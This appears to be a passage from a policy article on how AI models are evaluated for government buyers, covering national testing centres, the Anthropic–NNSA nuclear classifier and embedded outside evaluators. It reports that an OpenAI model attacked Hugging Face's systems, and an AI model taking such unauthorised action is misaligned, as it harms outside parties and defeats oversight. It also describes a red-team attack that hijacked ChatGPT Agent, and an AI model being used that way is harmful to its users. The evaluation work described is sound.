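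The centre's reports had not returned by November, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It clearly needs more influence, because Transformer reports that its tests seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision in the summer to block two Anthropic models using export controls.

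Purchasing officers have only limited access to test results. In March 2026 the centre agreed to help GSA evaluate models on USAi, GSA's shared platform (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). GSA said the work would produce guidelines and checklists that agencies could use to assess AI tools for their own missions. This help is useful but consists mainly of methods, and neither agency promised to tell purchasing officers how a particular model had performed.

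The centre's own evaluations also concentrate on national security. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made with the centre to help agencies judge a model's risk in that field (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). An agency buying a research assistant for a chemical laboratory should want a model's DualChem results, but they would be of little use to a benefits office.

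### Three joint projects

In July 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for a user. OpenAI gave the team early access so it could learn how the system was built. The team found two previously unknown security weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take over systems the agent was using and impersonate the user elsewhere. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

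The testers first thought other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. They changed their minds after combining ordinary software flaws with a method of misleading the AI model. Few agencies have expertise in both kinds of attack, so this was a good use of a central team. Every customer got the repair, including those unaware of the problem.

The British institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it non-public information about the safeguards' design and versions of the models with fewer protections. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI used to improve the safeguards. They exchanged findings quickly, so the testers could try again after each repair. Repeated testing like this is better for making a product safer than a single pass-or-fail test, but it is less useful as an independent verdict because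 by the end the testers have helped design what they are judging.

When Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, the NNSA could not share classified facts about weapons, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy or medicine. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial test questions, ran the classifier on them and had the NNSA check the results.

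Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful questions and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. These are good results for a first test, but a few hundred questions are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. If 150 of them were harmless, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on that rate at about 2%, or 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic also tried the classifier on real traffic, where it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second, more careful review cleared them.

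Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA could have built this classifier as well alone. Anthropic's engineers did not know which technical questions were cause for concern, and the NNSA had no popular chatbot to protect. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are meant to produce a similar exchange through briefings and shared benchmarks. But in the work with the NNSA, Anthropic wrote both the classifier and the test questions, and published the results. A buyer that wanted an independent test would have to ask the NNSA to write new questions and keep them secret.

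### Private evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Their promises came after an OpenAI model attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

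Access is much less useful without enough time to use it. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another organisation investigated that attack. They had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun working at the company. The team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other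 evaluators.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
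| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Transluce, subject to redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire publishes, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the strongest of these. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the two sides agreed on the categories of redaction in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open.

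METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

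That is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and public scrutiny, but readers must trust METR's judgement. They know that an outside team saw the evidence and roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A purchasing officer can rely on the report more than on a vendor's self-attestation, because METR does not sell the model, but would still have trouble using it to win a dispute.

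OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo has six people for four months and will publish two reports, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will stay only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will watch training runs and help debug them, with OpenAI's researchers as its "primary audience", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work could well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an audit.

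Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could check the logs and report any gap it found. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

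Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team. OpenAI wrote the programme's rules itself, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does address independence, with procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and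 cooling-off periods.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that the law gives bank examiners their access and a bank cannot replace them with more lenient ones, whereas an AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement. An evaluator that wants to return the next year may therefore soften its criticism, even if it owns no shares in the company and takes no money from it. The public announcements offer some protection, because a company that expelled METR after a critical report would have to explain why.

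Government testers and private evaluators are vulnerable to pressure from different sources. The White House could order the American centre to stay silent, but it has no such control over METR. A company can limit what METR sees, but would find it harder to refuse a laboratory with legal powers, if Congress created one. Having both is safer, particularly if they sometimes test the same model and compare results.

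### What an agency still has to do for itself

Shared testing is most useful for ruling out models. Suppose an agency is considering ten models, and a laboratory finds that seven are insecure or give poor answers in general use. Scoring 300 local questions takes 50 hours for each model, so the agency can do its own test in 150 hours instead of 500. It also doesn't need to repeat specialised work, such as looking for flaws that let an attacker hijack an agent.

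An agency has to find out whether the laboratory tested the product the agency is buying. An official can email the vendor to ask for the exact version tested, the settings and the date, and for face recognition, the threshold and the size of the database. If the vendor replies that the tested model was an earlier version, the official at least knows that the certificate belongs to a different product. If a private evaluator has examined the model, the official should also ask which findings the company redacted.

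Someone at the agency then has to try the system on local cases, and even a small test can reveal a large problem. If a police force had photographed 30 Black women who were not in the national database and searched for them at the lower threshold, the chance of at least one false match would have been 96%, based on NPL's 9.9% rate. For 30 white volunteers, it would have been about 1%. The force would have needed the volunteers' permission and photographs like those it actually uses, but no machine-learning expert. Such a result would have given the force a good reason to call the laboratory, though it would not have established the exact error rates.

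The agency also has to record what happens after deployment, since a national laboratory will not hear about a claimant who lost a month's rent or a shopper whom police questioned by mistake. The agency can send those cases to the laboratory, which can add them to its next test. An official with the authority to change the setting or switch the system off has to read the test results. Britain's police went back to the setting that produced more false matches, despite a clear finding from an excellent laboratory.
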